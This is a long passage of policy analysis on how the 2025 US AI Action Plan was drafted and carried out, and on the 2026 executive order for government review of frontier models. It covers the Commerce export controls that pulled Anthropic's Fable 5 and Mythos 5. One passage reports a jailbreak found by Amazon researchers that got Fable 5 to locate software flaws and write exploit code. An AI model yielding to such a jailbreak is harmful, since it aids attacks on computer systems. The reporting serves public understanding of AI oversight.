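A formal request of this kind matters partly because officials cannot easily question many outsiders informally. According to Ball, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an official who wants the same information from more than nine outsiders to go through a long approval process. Private briefings by AI companies were a poor substitute. Company policy staff tended to bring a script for officials who knew little, and grew nervous when Ball asked their researchers technical questions. He suspected he had known more about the leading laboratories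 before he joined the government.

Ball read many of the comments. He said a small number were extremely useful, especially some detailed ones on power for data centres, a subject he was still learning about. Others surprised him but did not change the plan. Dairy farmers' groups wrote in, for instance. He wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he found too few proposals he felt sure of.

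CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* credited the plan with incorporating many of the respondents' recommendations. But CSET was itself a respondent, and with 10,000 submissions, almost any recommendation will match somebody's. Ball's own timeline suggests that the comments had a smaller role, probably filling gaps in an outline he already had. He did most of the research before he joined the White House, and when he looked back at his February notes, he found them "pretty close" to the final plan.

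### Holding the pen

Ball spent much of his first two weeks writing. He estimated that the draft in late April was about three-quarters the same as the final text. He was "holding the pen", which in Washington means drafting a document and deciding which comments go in. Agencies send comments that contradict one another, and the drafter must choose between them. For this reason, Tom Kalil, the second-in-command at OSTP under Obama, made "own the paper" one of his office's principles.

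The lack of an agriculture section is the clearest sign that the plan's content depended on who drafted it. One drafter lacked conviction about the section, though nobody seems to have vetoed it. Agriculture appears only as an example in recommendations about other subjects.

Drafting the plan gave Ball much less freedom on chip exports. After leaving, he argued for a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, without the country groups that had made Biden's 2025 rule unpopular abroad. He had left this out of the plan because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own rules. The plan covers the enforcement of existing export controls, as well as controls on parts of chipmaking machines. Drafters apparently have much more influence over subjects that no agency has claimed than over those where an agency already has the legal power to decide.

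The three-quarters figure may also understate the agencies' role, because a recommendation can keep the same subject through every draft despite changes to all the details that decide its effect, such as which agency leads. Ball compared the April draft to a blurred photograph that the agencies' comments brought into focus, and said the blurred version would have been useless.

### Clearance, passage by passage

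When the White House develops a policy, it normally invites every agency with a stake (with "equities", in the local jargon) to discuss the idea and comment on successive drafts. The process ends with clearance. Ball followed the normal route for the three executive orders that Trump signed on the day of the plan's release, because such orders bind agencies. The plan bound nobody, so his superiors let him design something quicker:

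1. He divided the draft by objective. The published text has 30 objectives, such as building up federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. Each has a paragraph of explanation and one or more recommended actions.
2. He sent each agency the passages that named it or touched its work. An agency named in only one action still received all the actions under that objective. The Commerce Department appears so often that it saw nearly the whole plan.
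3. He negotiated the passages separately, which made 20 to 40 small interagency processes running at once. Some of the talks were about wording. In others he was trying to persuade an agency's leaders that the task was worth doing, often by going to see them.
4. About a month before publication, he gave the full text to the other White House offices, which could comment on any part of it.
5. At the last minute the agencies received the full text too, but he asked them to clear only their own passages.

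Steps 2 to 5 took about two and a half months. Ball said he split up the text because he did not want the whole government commenting on everything. He expected some career officials to object out of habit and good ideas to be dropped. He also feared that officials would leak proposals they wanted to stop, and someone who had seen only two pages could do less damage.

An agency that saw only its own passages could not point out that a recommendation elsewhere in the plan duplicated its work or made it harder. Ball knew this risk, since he described how a White House staffer might have an idea without realising that the State Department already does the same thing. He relied on the other White House offices, and on his own judgement of who had a stake, to catch such problems.

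He also used AI chatbots to prepare for objections, describing an idea in general terms and asking how, for instance, a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission might respond. He thought this saved him a meeting or two on some subjects. White House computers could not run chatbots, and he said he never showed a chatbot any of the draft.

For policies that do go to a full interagency meeting, Ball advises settling everything important beforehand. The organiser finds a helpful contact in each agency, works out what that person and the agency want, looks for conflicts between agencies, and negotiates privately until the main points are agreed. The meeting then confirms the deal and settles the details. OSTP has particular reason to work this way, because if a department raises a new objection in the meeting, OSTP cannot overrule it and other departments may join in. Ball's first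 interagency meeting was "a disaster", and a more experienced colleague from the West Wing rescued it. By the second or third, he was getting better at it.

### The cut in National Security Council staff

About a month into clearance, the White House abruptly shrank its strongest coordinating office, the National Security Council (NSC). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 23 May that Trump and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, were cutting the NSC's staff of 350 by about half and abolishing much of its committee system, in which junior groups prepared papers for deputies, who prepared them for cabinet secretaries. More than 100 officials were put on leave that Friday, according to Atwood, Maher and Marquardt's *More than 100 National Security Council staffers put on administrative leave*. In NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign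 policy shakeup* (2025), one of the dismissed officials said staff learned at 4:30 that afternoon and had to leave by 5.

In most administrations, OSTP is what Ball called the NSC's "little brother" on technology, and his predecessors had advised him to befriend his counterparts at the NSC and take on some of their tasks. After the cut, many of the technology policies that the NSC had been handling passed to OSTP by default, and anything to do with AI passed to Ball. For example, he would inherit a draft executive order and have to consult the agencies to work out what it should contain.

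Ball thought the change made OSTP stronger inside the White House and perhaps weaker outside it. When all the president's senior aides agree, even a cabinet secretary usually has to compromise. Without the NSC, that coalition had less influence. The administration also preferred to leave rules to the departments. Ball had heard that White House staff heavily influenced Biden's controls on AI chips, whereas the attitude under Trump was that Commerce should handle its own rules.

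The gain may not have lasted. Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* that the NSC, at Rubio's direction, was hiring again before the end of the year.

### One recommendation: AI export packages

The recommendation on AI exports is one of the easier ones to trace because officials have described its origin and results. Kratsios traced the idea to Trump's first term, when he tried to talk foreign ministers out of buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. He found that they would not switch, even when he thought the Western equipment was better, because the United States could not offer a complete package with financing. He wanted American companies to sell AI as a bundle of chips, cloud services, models and applications that a technology minister could buy without having to assemble the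 parts.

In the published text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, this became a single recommended action. It called for the Commerce Department to set up a programme to collect proposals from groups of companies and choose among them. Five other bodies, including the State Department and the Export-Import Bank, would then help to arrange the deals. Ball has not described the negotiations over this passage. Under his rule, Commerce and the other five would each have received the same paragraph and action, while other agencies, such as the Energy Department, would probably not have seen them until the end.

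The idea also needed an executive order, because OSTP could not make Commerce run a programme. Ball led the drafting of that order too, and this time every affected agency could work through the whole text. Trump signed it on the day the plan came out, which turned the plan's recommendation into a requirement. Commerce started the programme in October 2025, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later*.

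Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that by 27 August 2026, Commerce had received 78 applications and publicly named no winners. Commerce had said it would announce its choices after an interagency review. The audit also found no public financing commitment for any chosen package. The Export-Import Bank had launched an AI initiative but did not yet have anything to finance. Ball's quick method had got the idea into the plan, but the departments still had to agree on which companies would benefit, which was probably harder.

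### What agencies had done by August 2026

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), but little in the text obliged agencies to do so. AEI, a conservative think tank, pointed out that about a third of the actions had no lead agency. The plan also had no timetable and no clear promise of new money. Ball himself said that the parts of executive orders that get done are those with deadlines. Before the plan was published, Axios' sources for *What's inside Trump's 20-page AI action plan* (2025) had called it largely a statement of aspirations.

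The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations (totals depend on how one divides the text) and looked for public evidence on each. Thirteen months after publication, it judged 7 complete, 54 partly carried out and 9 in progress, and could not verify the other 33. "Complete" means only that an agency had produced the document or programme in question, whether or not anything had changed as a result.

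| Recommendation | Who was to act | Position on 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate foreign frontier models | CAISI | Evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI; no public sign of how agencies use them |
| Make AI tools easy for agencies to buy | General Services Administration | Working platforms and negotiated contracts; auditors found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases |
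| Build automated, remotely operated laboratories | National Science Foundation and others | A $400 million network announced |
| Offer federal land for data centres | Agencies with large landholdings | Energy Department chose four sites; no completed data centre |
| Create a market in computing power | Three bodies, none in the lead | No federal market |
| Enforce screening of synthetic DNA orders | No lead named | Biden's 2024 framework still in force; no new enforcement found |
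| Help DNA makers share data on suspicious customers | OSTP | Nothing found |

Agencies did best where they could act alone by publishing something or opening a programme, and worst where an action required construction, money from Congress or another party's consent. This is partly because Ball aimed for actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, which made some of them very easy. But the last line of the table is awkward for OSTP, the drafters' own office. OSTP needed only to bring companies and officials together, and Ball called convening people the White House's main power. It may have done this privately, but the auditors found no evidence of it.

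Some of the 33 unverified items are probably secret. Ball thought that one of the hardest tasks would be getting the intelligence agencies to track foreign frontier models, and if they now do it well, the public may never find out. The Wilson Center's sympathies may have affected its explanation of the delays more than its totals. It attributed the lack of finished infrastructure to the difficulty of building anything in America and declined to blame the administration.

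The count may also include work that agencies would have done anyway. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. The National Science Foundation's scheme to give researchers computing power, which the plan proposed to continue, dates from 2024. In his last weeks in the job, Ball noticed that agencies had begun to cite the plan in support of projects it did not directly call for. He was pleased, since he had hoped for a "rallying cry". But the staff of Mosse's aid project invoked policy in much the same way, and an outsider who counts such citations will overestimate how much the plan changed.

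Coordination across agencies moved slowly. Under the plan, the council of agencies' chief AI officers was to become the main place for agencies to work together on using AI. Eleven months later, Denford, Dawson and Desouza could identify only nine members, compared with 17 under Biden, and described the new council as still in the early stages of organisation (*From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, 2026). They also found that only 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts, and that the Defense Department accounted for nearly all the money. That department had moved fast, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026, GovCIO reported.

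OSTP was supposed to oversee all this, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios. But it had lost people who knew the plan well. Ball left partly because he doubted that he was good at making agencies do things. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, also left after the plan was published (FedScoop, *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*). Ball's method for handling a stalled recommendation was to try to settle it with the agency first and then call the chief of staff. That works only while someone at OSTP is tracking the recommendations and the chief of staff still cares about them. By July 2026, the White House had turned its attention to newer dangers. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, found that the White House's response to security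 vulnerabilities had departed from the plan.

### Was it as harmonious as Ball says?

Ball described the White House as a "dynamic, collaborative, congenial place to work", with none of the turf wars he had heard about from earlier administrations. Officials said the same to Axios in May 2025 while defending the NSC cuts. One argued that the old committees might suit presidents whose secretaries fought each other, but that Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and their colleagues all liked each other. These comments are weak corroboration because the officials belonged to the same administration as Ball and were justifying the removal of the system that settles disputes between departments.

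Ball's stories include more conflict than his summary does. He called some agencies "almost entirely incorrigible", particularly those whose top offices control everything their staff tell the White House. Career officials sent him documents to clear within two hours and left out the background, which he took as proof that the "deep state" is real. He said that officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep rivals out of the room. He avoided naming names, so these may be general observations rather than events from the writing of the plan. Still, he probably met some bureaucratic conflict himself, since he knows so much about its methods.

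Some of the problems Ball described came from confusion rather than conflicting aims. He said that perhaps 20 government employees a week would separately ask the same AI company how much electricity it would need, because none of them knew the others were asking. This was a failure to coordinate in Bendor and Hammond's sense, and a shared document would have solved it. Ball also complained that White House staff could not use Google Docs.

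Efficiency also depended on the department. Commerce had the most to do under the plan, and the Statecraft interviewer cited reports that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, was personally approving every contract above $100,000, which had left more than 200 contracts waiting at the federal weather and oceans agency alone. Ball agreed that concentrating authority in cabinet secretaries works badly when a secretary micromanages.

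No official on the other side of his 20 to 40 negotiations seems to have published an account of them, so outsiders do not know whether any agency gave way reluctantly or watered down its passage. Congress set up OSTP as an agency, so its emails fall under the Freedom of Information Act. Some may eventually be released, although the law lets agencies withhold internal drafts.

It was also easier for officials to get along over this plan than over most documents, because it took no money or powers from any department, and an agency that disliked a recommendation could clear it and then do nothing. Ball conceded that the good atmosphere might be partly because the administration was new, and he expected turf wars once people began carrying out the plan. Within a year, Bessent, one of the colleagues said to get along, was in a dispute with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According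 to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved in AI, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

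## The US executive order on frontier models, May and June 2026

Bessent and Cairncross fell out over the government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. That response became Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off a ceremony to sign a nearly identical text.

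Most accounts of those weeks come from unnamed officials and industry representatives, many of whom had just won or lost an argument. But the May draft leaked, so outsiders can compare it with the order Trump signed.

### From Mythos to a draft order

Officials knew about Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in February, according to a Politico report summarised by The Daily Beast. That month, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, after a public clash between the company and the Pentagon (AP, *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*). Anthropic had tried to keep the military from using its software for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

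Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The company said the model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it gave access only to a small group of companies and researchers. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

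The job of writing an order went to Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021 to centralise digital policy. Cairncross had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and had little experience of cybersecurity. According to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross* (2026), he got the assignment because Trump and Wiles trusted him. At the end of April, his office began meeting OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and its lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements.

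Officials considered much stronger measures at first. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that one early draft would have required companies to give the government early access to new models, and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said publicly that future models might go through an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Wiles posted on 6 May that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett later said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI models, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. By 20 May, the review in the draft was voluntary.

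Accounts differ on how far other agencies took part. Three officials told Politico that Cairncross's office tried to rush the first draft through before several agencies were comfortable with its language, and that the draft met so much resistance that it was "effectively torn up". TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) cites a later Politico source, who said the version that reached Trump had stayed confidential and never went through the interagency process. Both accounts may be right, since Cairncross's office may have circulated an early draft, met resistance and then shared a later one with fewer people. If so, it gave up the main benefit of interagency clearance, which is that agencies find it harder to disown a text they have agreed to.

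### Why Treasury gained a leading role

The Treasury had done little on AI policy before Mythos. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks, would normally have been central to a response like this. But it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes.

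The National Security Council's cyber staff were weaker still. Only a handful remained after the cuts of 2025, and one serving and four former officials told Politico that the team did not seem to have been active in drafting the order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House effort included the council, but its sources were at AI companies and may have been dealing with other council staff. The council had a strong cyber team under Biden, when the national cyber directors struggled for influence, but a former national security official said that under Trump top priorities went through Cairncross's office because Wiles trusted him so much.

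However, Cairncross's office had only about three dozen staff, down from nearly 100 under Biden, and few of them worked on policy. Bessent had a large department, a legal responsibility for protecting the financial system, and worried bankers calling him. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told Bessent that he was concerned about the speed of the government's response. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent's quarrel with Cairncross began in the early stages of this work.

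The draft put the Treasury in charge of a new "clearinghouse" where government and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also put the Treasury first among the three bodies that would design the review of frontier models. A technology industry source asked Axios what the department's "substantive expertise in this area" was. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Bessent's standing with Trump and the banks explains the assignment better than his department's existing expertise does.

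Cairncross gained less from leading the drafting than Ball had. His office ended up with a say in nearly everything but did not have sole charge of any of it. Mitchell's sources said on 20 May that the order would give his office 60 days to write the framework for reviewing models. The leaked draft gave that task to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and required them only to consult his office. Either her sources had seen an older draft or he had lost the task in the final days.

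### Three camps and their reasons

In late May, two senior White House officials described three camps to Politico. One of the officials had clearly wanted the order signed and insisted that it was "postponed", not cancelled, so the account unsurprisingly presents the order's supporters as the moderates.

David Sacks represented those who wanted the least government involvement. He had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He argued that the main danger came from abroad, because Chinese models and others would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He therefore wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems instead of slowing American laboratories, which he said were already cooperating voluntarily. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also lobbied against the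 order. Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, supported Sacks inside the White House.

Bessent and Wiles wanted companies to give the government a first look at new models so it could make sure criminals and hostile states could not exploit them. Bessent especially feared attacks on the banking system. One of the two officials placed Wiles in the middle but called her "a bit more hawkish" than that. Yet in her post of 6 May she also promised to get the best and safest technology out "rapidly", and she joined Sacks in playing down Hassett's remark about medicines. Wiles and Sacks disagreed about whether the government should have a regular early look, but neither was publicly asking for a power to forbid a release.

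Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. According to two officials outside their camp, they feared that someone would misuse such models and wanted to keep them from China, and Hegseth thought the draft order did not go far enough. The Pentagon declined to comment, so these reasons are secondhand. The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic, which made Mythos, in court after declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the department's position came from fear of the model and how much from that dispute.

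In a separate dispute, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the job of testing the models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within days, its staff had to take the web page down, and a source told Axios that nobody had explained why.

### The cancelled signing

According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks attended official briefings on the order in the week of the planned ceremony and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the following afternoon.

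Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Lawfare reported that neither Bessent nor Cairncross had advance notice. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

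Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives could not come. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, named Amodei, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. A poor turnout may have made it easier to cancel the signing, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Trump could have moved the date or signed without guests, and in June he did sign in private.

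Sacks was also an investor. As AI adviser he had been a "special government employee", a status for temporary government staff, and the Office of Government Ethics had required his venture firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report from September, describes a multibillion-dollar portfolio that includes Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some officials privately researched his businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but the article does not report what they found. His investments gave him an interest in the outcome, but they don't prove why he called, since he had argued for light regulation throughout his time in office. Musk and Zuckerberg had a more direct interest because the order would have covered any sufficiently capable model their own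 companies built.

### What changed between the draft and the signed order

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross began trying to revive the order. On Monday 1 June, Trump worked out a compromise at a meeting with Bessent, Cairncross and Hegseth, which Sacks joined by phone, according to Duncan and Zakrzewski's Washington Post report, *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (2026). Trump signed the order the next day.

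The draft that a source gave to Gizmodo for *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* matches the signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), almost word for word. This is good evidence that the leak was genuine, but the draft is dated only "May XX" and may not be the exact version that was ready for signature on 21 May.

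| Subject | Signed order | Change from the leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to covered frontier models | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners | Draft allowed up to 90 days |
| Who designates a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA, after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others | None |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models | None |
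| Classified benchmark and voluntary framework, within 60 days | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting Wiles (through Cairncross), Kratsios and the commerce secretary (through the National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Draft named the institute's director but not the commerce secretary |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws, within 30 days | Treasury, consulting Cairncross, NSA and CISA | None |
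| Defence of civilian federal systems, within 30 days | CISA, consulting the budget office, the national security adviser and Cairncross | None |
| Defence of military and classified systems, within 30 days | Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems | None |
| Search for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, within 30 days | Budget office, with Cairncross and CISA | None |
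| More hiring of cybersecurity specialists, within 60 days | Office of Personnel Management | None |
| Prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. A developer that gave partners a month's head start could therefore show the government a model two months before the public saw it. Both versions set a maximum but no minimum, so a company could offer a week and still be within the framework. The New York Times had reported a minimum of 14 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

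Lawyers may have added the commerce secretary as a correction, since the order elsewhere addresses agencies inside departments through their secretaries. Or the addition may be a small concession in the dispute over testing. Neither version mentions CAISI, though both name the institute it belongs to.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* criticised the role for Wiles as a sign that the White House had put politics ahead of technical knowledge. But under the order she is consulted "through the National Cyber Director", so in practice the clause probably brings in Cairncross's office. The director of the NSA, which has some of the government's best cybersecurity specialists, makes the technical decision about which models count.

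That decision rests on a classified threshold. Ball objected that even researchers at the laboratories would mostly be unable to tell whether they were crossing it. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks said officials had agreed that the order would apply only to models that were a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The order contains no such limit. If officials did agree to it, they did so orally, and the NSA's director can set the threshold lower.

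### The companion memorandum, NSPM-11

On 5 June, Trump signed a directive on the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and required national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff without delay. The defence secretary and intelligence chiefs had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

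The order asks companies to cooperate, but the memorandum sets terms for those that want government business. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, weaken or materially change an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated" conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one in writing to Kratsios and the national security adviser.

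The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but its contract clauses seem to respond to the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier had tried to restrict how the military used its model. Hegseth's camp got little of what it wanted from the voluntary order but much more from the memorandum, which binds the agencies that buy AI.

The two documents also divide the work differently. The memorandum gives no tasks to the Commerce Department and several to the Energy Department, which the order does not mention. It also has the national security adviser review a joint strategy for managing AI risks before agencies publish it. It gives the NSA further work, including partnerships to help willing companies protect their models from theft and from "distillation" attacks, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a rival.

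### How much the telephone calls decided

Sacks's opponents blamed him for the cancellation. One official said he had called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it", and Wiles told colleagues that Sacks had changed the president's mind at the last minute. They had a motive to blame him, since that was easier than admitting that the president disliked their policy. But a source hostile to the order told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and that Sacks also hated the text. At least three people called Trump, so outsiders can't tell which of them mattered most.

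Even so, the calls probably stopped the signing. The White House had already sent the invitations, the cabinet members most involved expected it to go ahead, and Sacks had seemed content days before. Someone without direct access to Trump could hardly have reopened the question that late.

Their effect on the text was much smaller. The signed order, which appeared twelve days later, kept the clearinghouse, the NSA's role and the voluntary framework that Bessent and Wiles had negotiated. The one large change was their concession to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying releases, but the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

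Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quoted a source who said Sacks had secured the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models as well as the shorter window, and that he and Baasch had pushed for the ban on licensing. But the leaked draft already had a voluntary framework, a special category for advanced models and the ban on licensing, in the same words. If Sacks won those points, he won them before 21 May, while officials were still arguing over drafts. The move from compulsory to voluntary review was also a much bigger retreat than any that followed the calls. Reports that focused on Thursday morning probably overstated what the calls achieved and understated what his side had already won.

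Direct access to Trump had a more lasting effect on a later proposal. In the summer, Demis Hassabis of Google pitched an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Many executives liked the idea. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, separately told Trump they disliked it, and he declined to set it up. Officials complained to AI companies that it was hard to build agreement when chief executives kept contacting the president directly.

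### Would voluntary review harden into licensing?

Sacks mainly objected that companies would come to treat a voluntary review as permission to release a model. They would wait for officials to finish, and American models would come out later while Chinese developers caught up. He also feared that a future administration could easily make the procedure compulsory. He kept making the argument after winning the shorter window, and warned on the day of the signing that "bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger".

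Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), answered him in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, published on the website Lawfare while the order's fate was still undecided. They accepted that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, that 90 days is a real burden for a company racing its rivals, and that officials who help choose "trusted partners" could use that power to favour some businesses. But they pointed out that the drafters had anticipated fears of licensing and included a disclaimer in the text. They thought an order this mild was about the least the government could do.

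They also argued that if it were cancelled, officials would keep making demands of the laboratories privately, case by case, with no settled rules, and would probably regulate in a panic after a serious AI-enabled attack. Frazier had earlier proposed a similar review period with Ball, so he was not a neutral judge.

The disclaimer prevents officials from reading section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but Sacks was right that it could not bind a later administration. A president can replace one executive order with another, as Trump had done with Biden's.

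The evidence better supports the argument about private demands. By 22 May, with no order in force, the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, while OpenAI faced less scrutiny over its plans for the almost equally capable GPT-5.5. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that Axios described as effectively a licensing regime. Commerce used a different legal power, which the disclaimer did not cover.

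## How the US reviewed frontier models after June 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. A small group of companies and institutions got Mythos 5 for defensive security work, and the general public got Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to stop it from helping hackers. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both. The order's voluntary review procedure was not due until 1 August, so officials handled both this case and OpenAI's next release without it.

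### The export controls of 12 June

The administration had considered export controls before, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecoms company access to the earlier Mythos model, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Officials held off when Anthropic cut the company off. They were worried about links to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

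The June action began with a report from Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. This description comes from Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it may understate the problem.

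Accounts of the next few hours differ. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Both accounts may be true, if officials asked for a pause and Anthropic refused because it thought the evidence was weak.

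Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is true, one part of the government approved the model and another withdrew it within days.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and reportedly gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

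Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the models off the market for Americans too. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger. That suggests the aim went beyond controlling exports.

### The legal power behind the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department fairly regularly sends these letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China.

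This letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation covering products at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

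Mayer Brown found both uses new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The letter also restricted every foreign national because of a risk from a few countries. The firm acknowledged that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

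Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for new controls of this kind, whether it had measured rival models against the same standard, and who could restore access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls before the end of the month, which probably makes a court ruling on Commerce's legal theory less likely.

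### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Amodei, who had clashed with the administration for months, mostly left the talks to colleagues, including his co-founder Tom Brown. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) said this reduced the friction.

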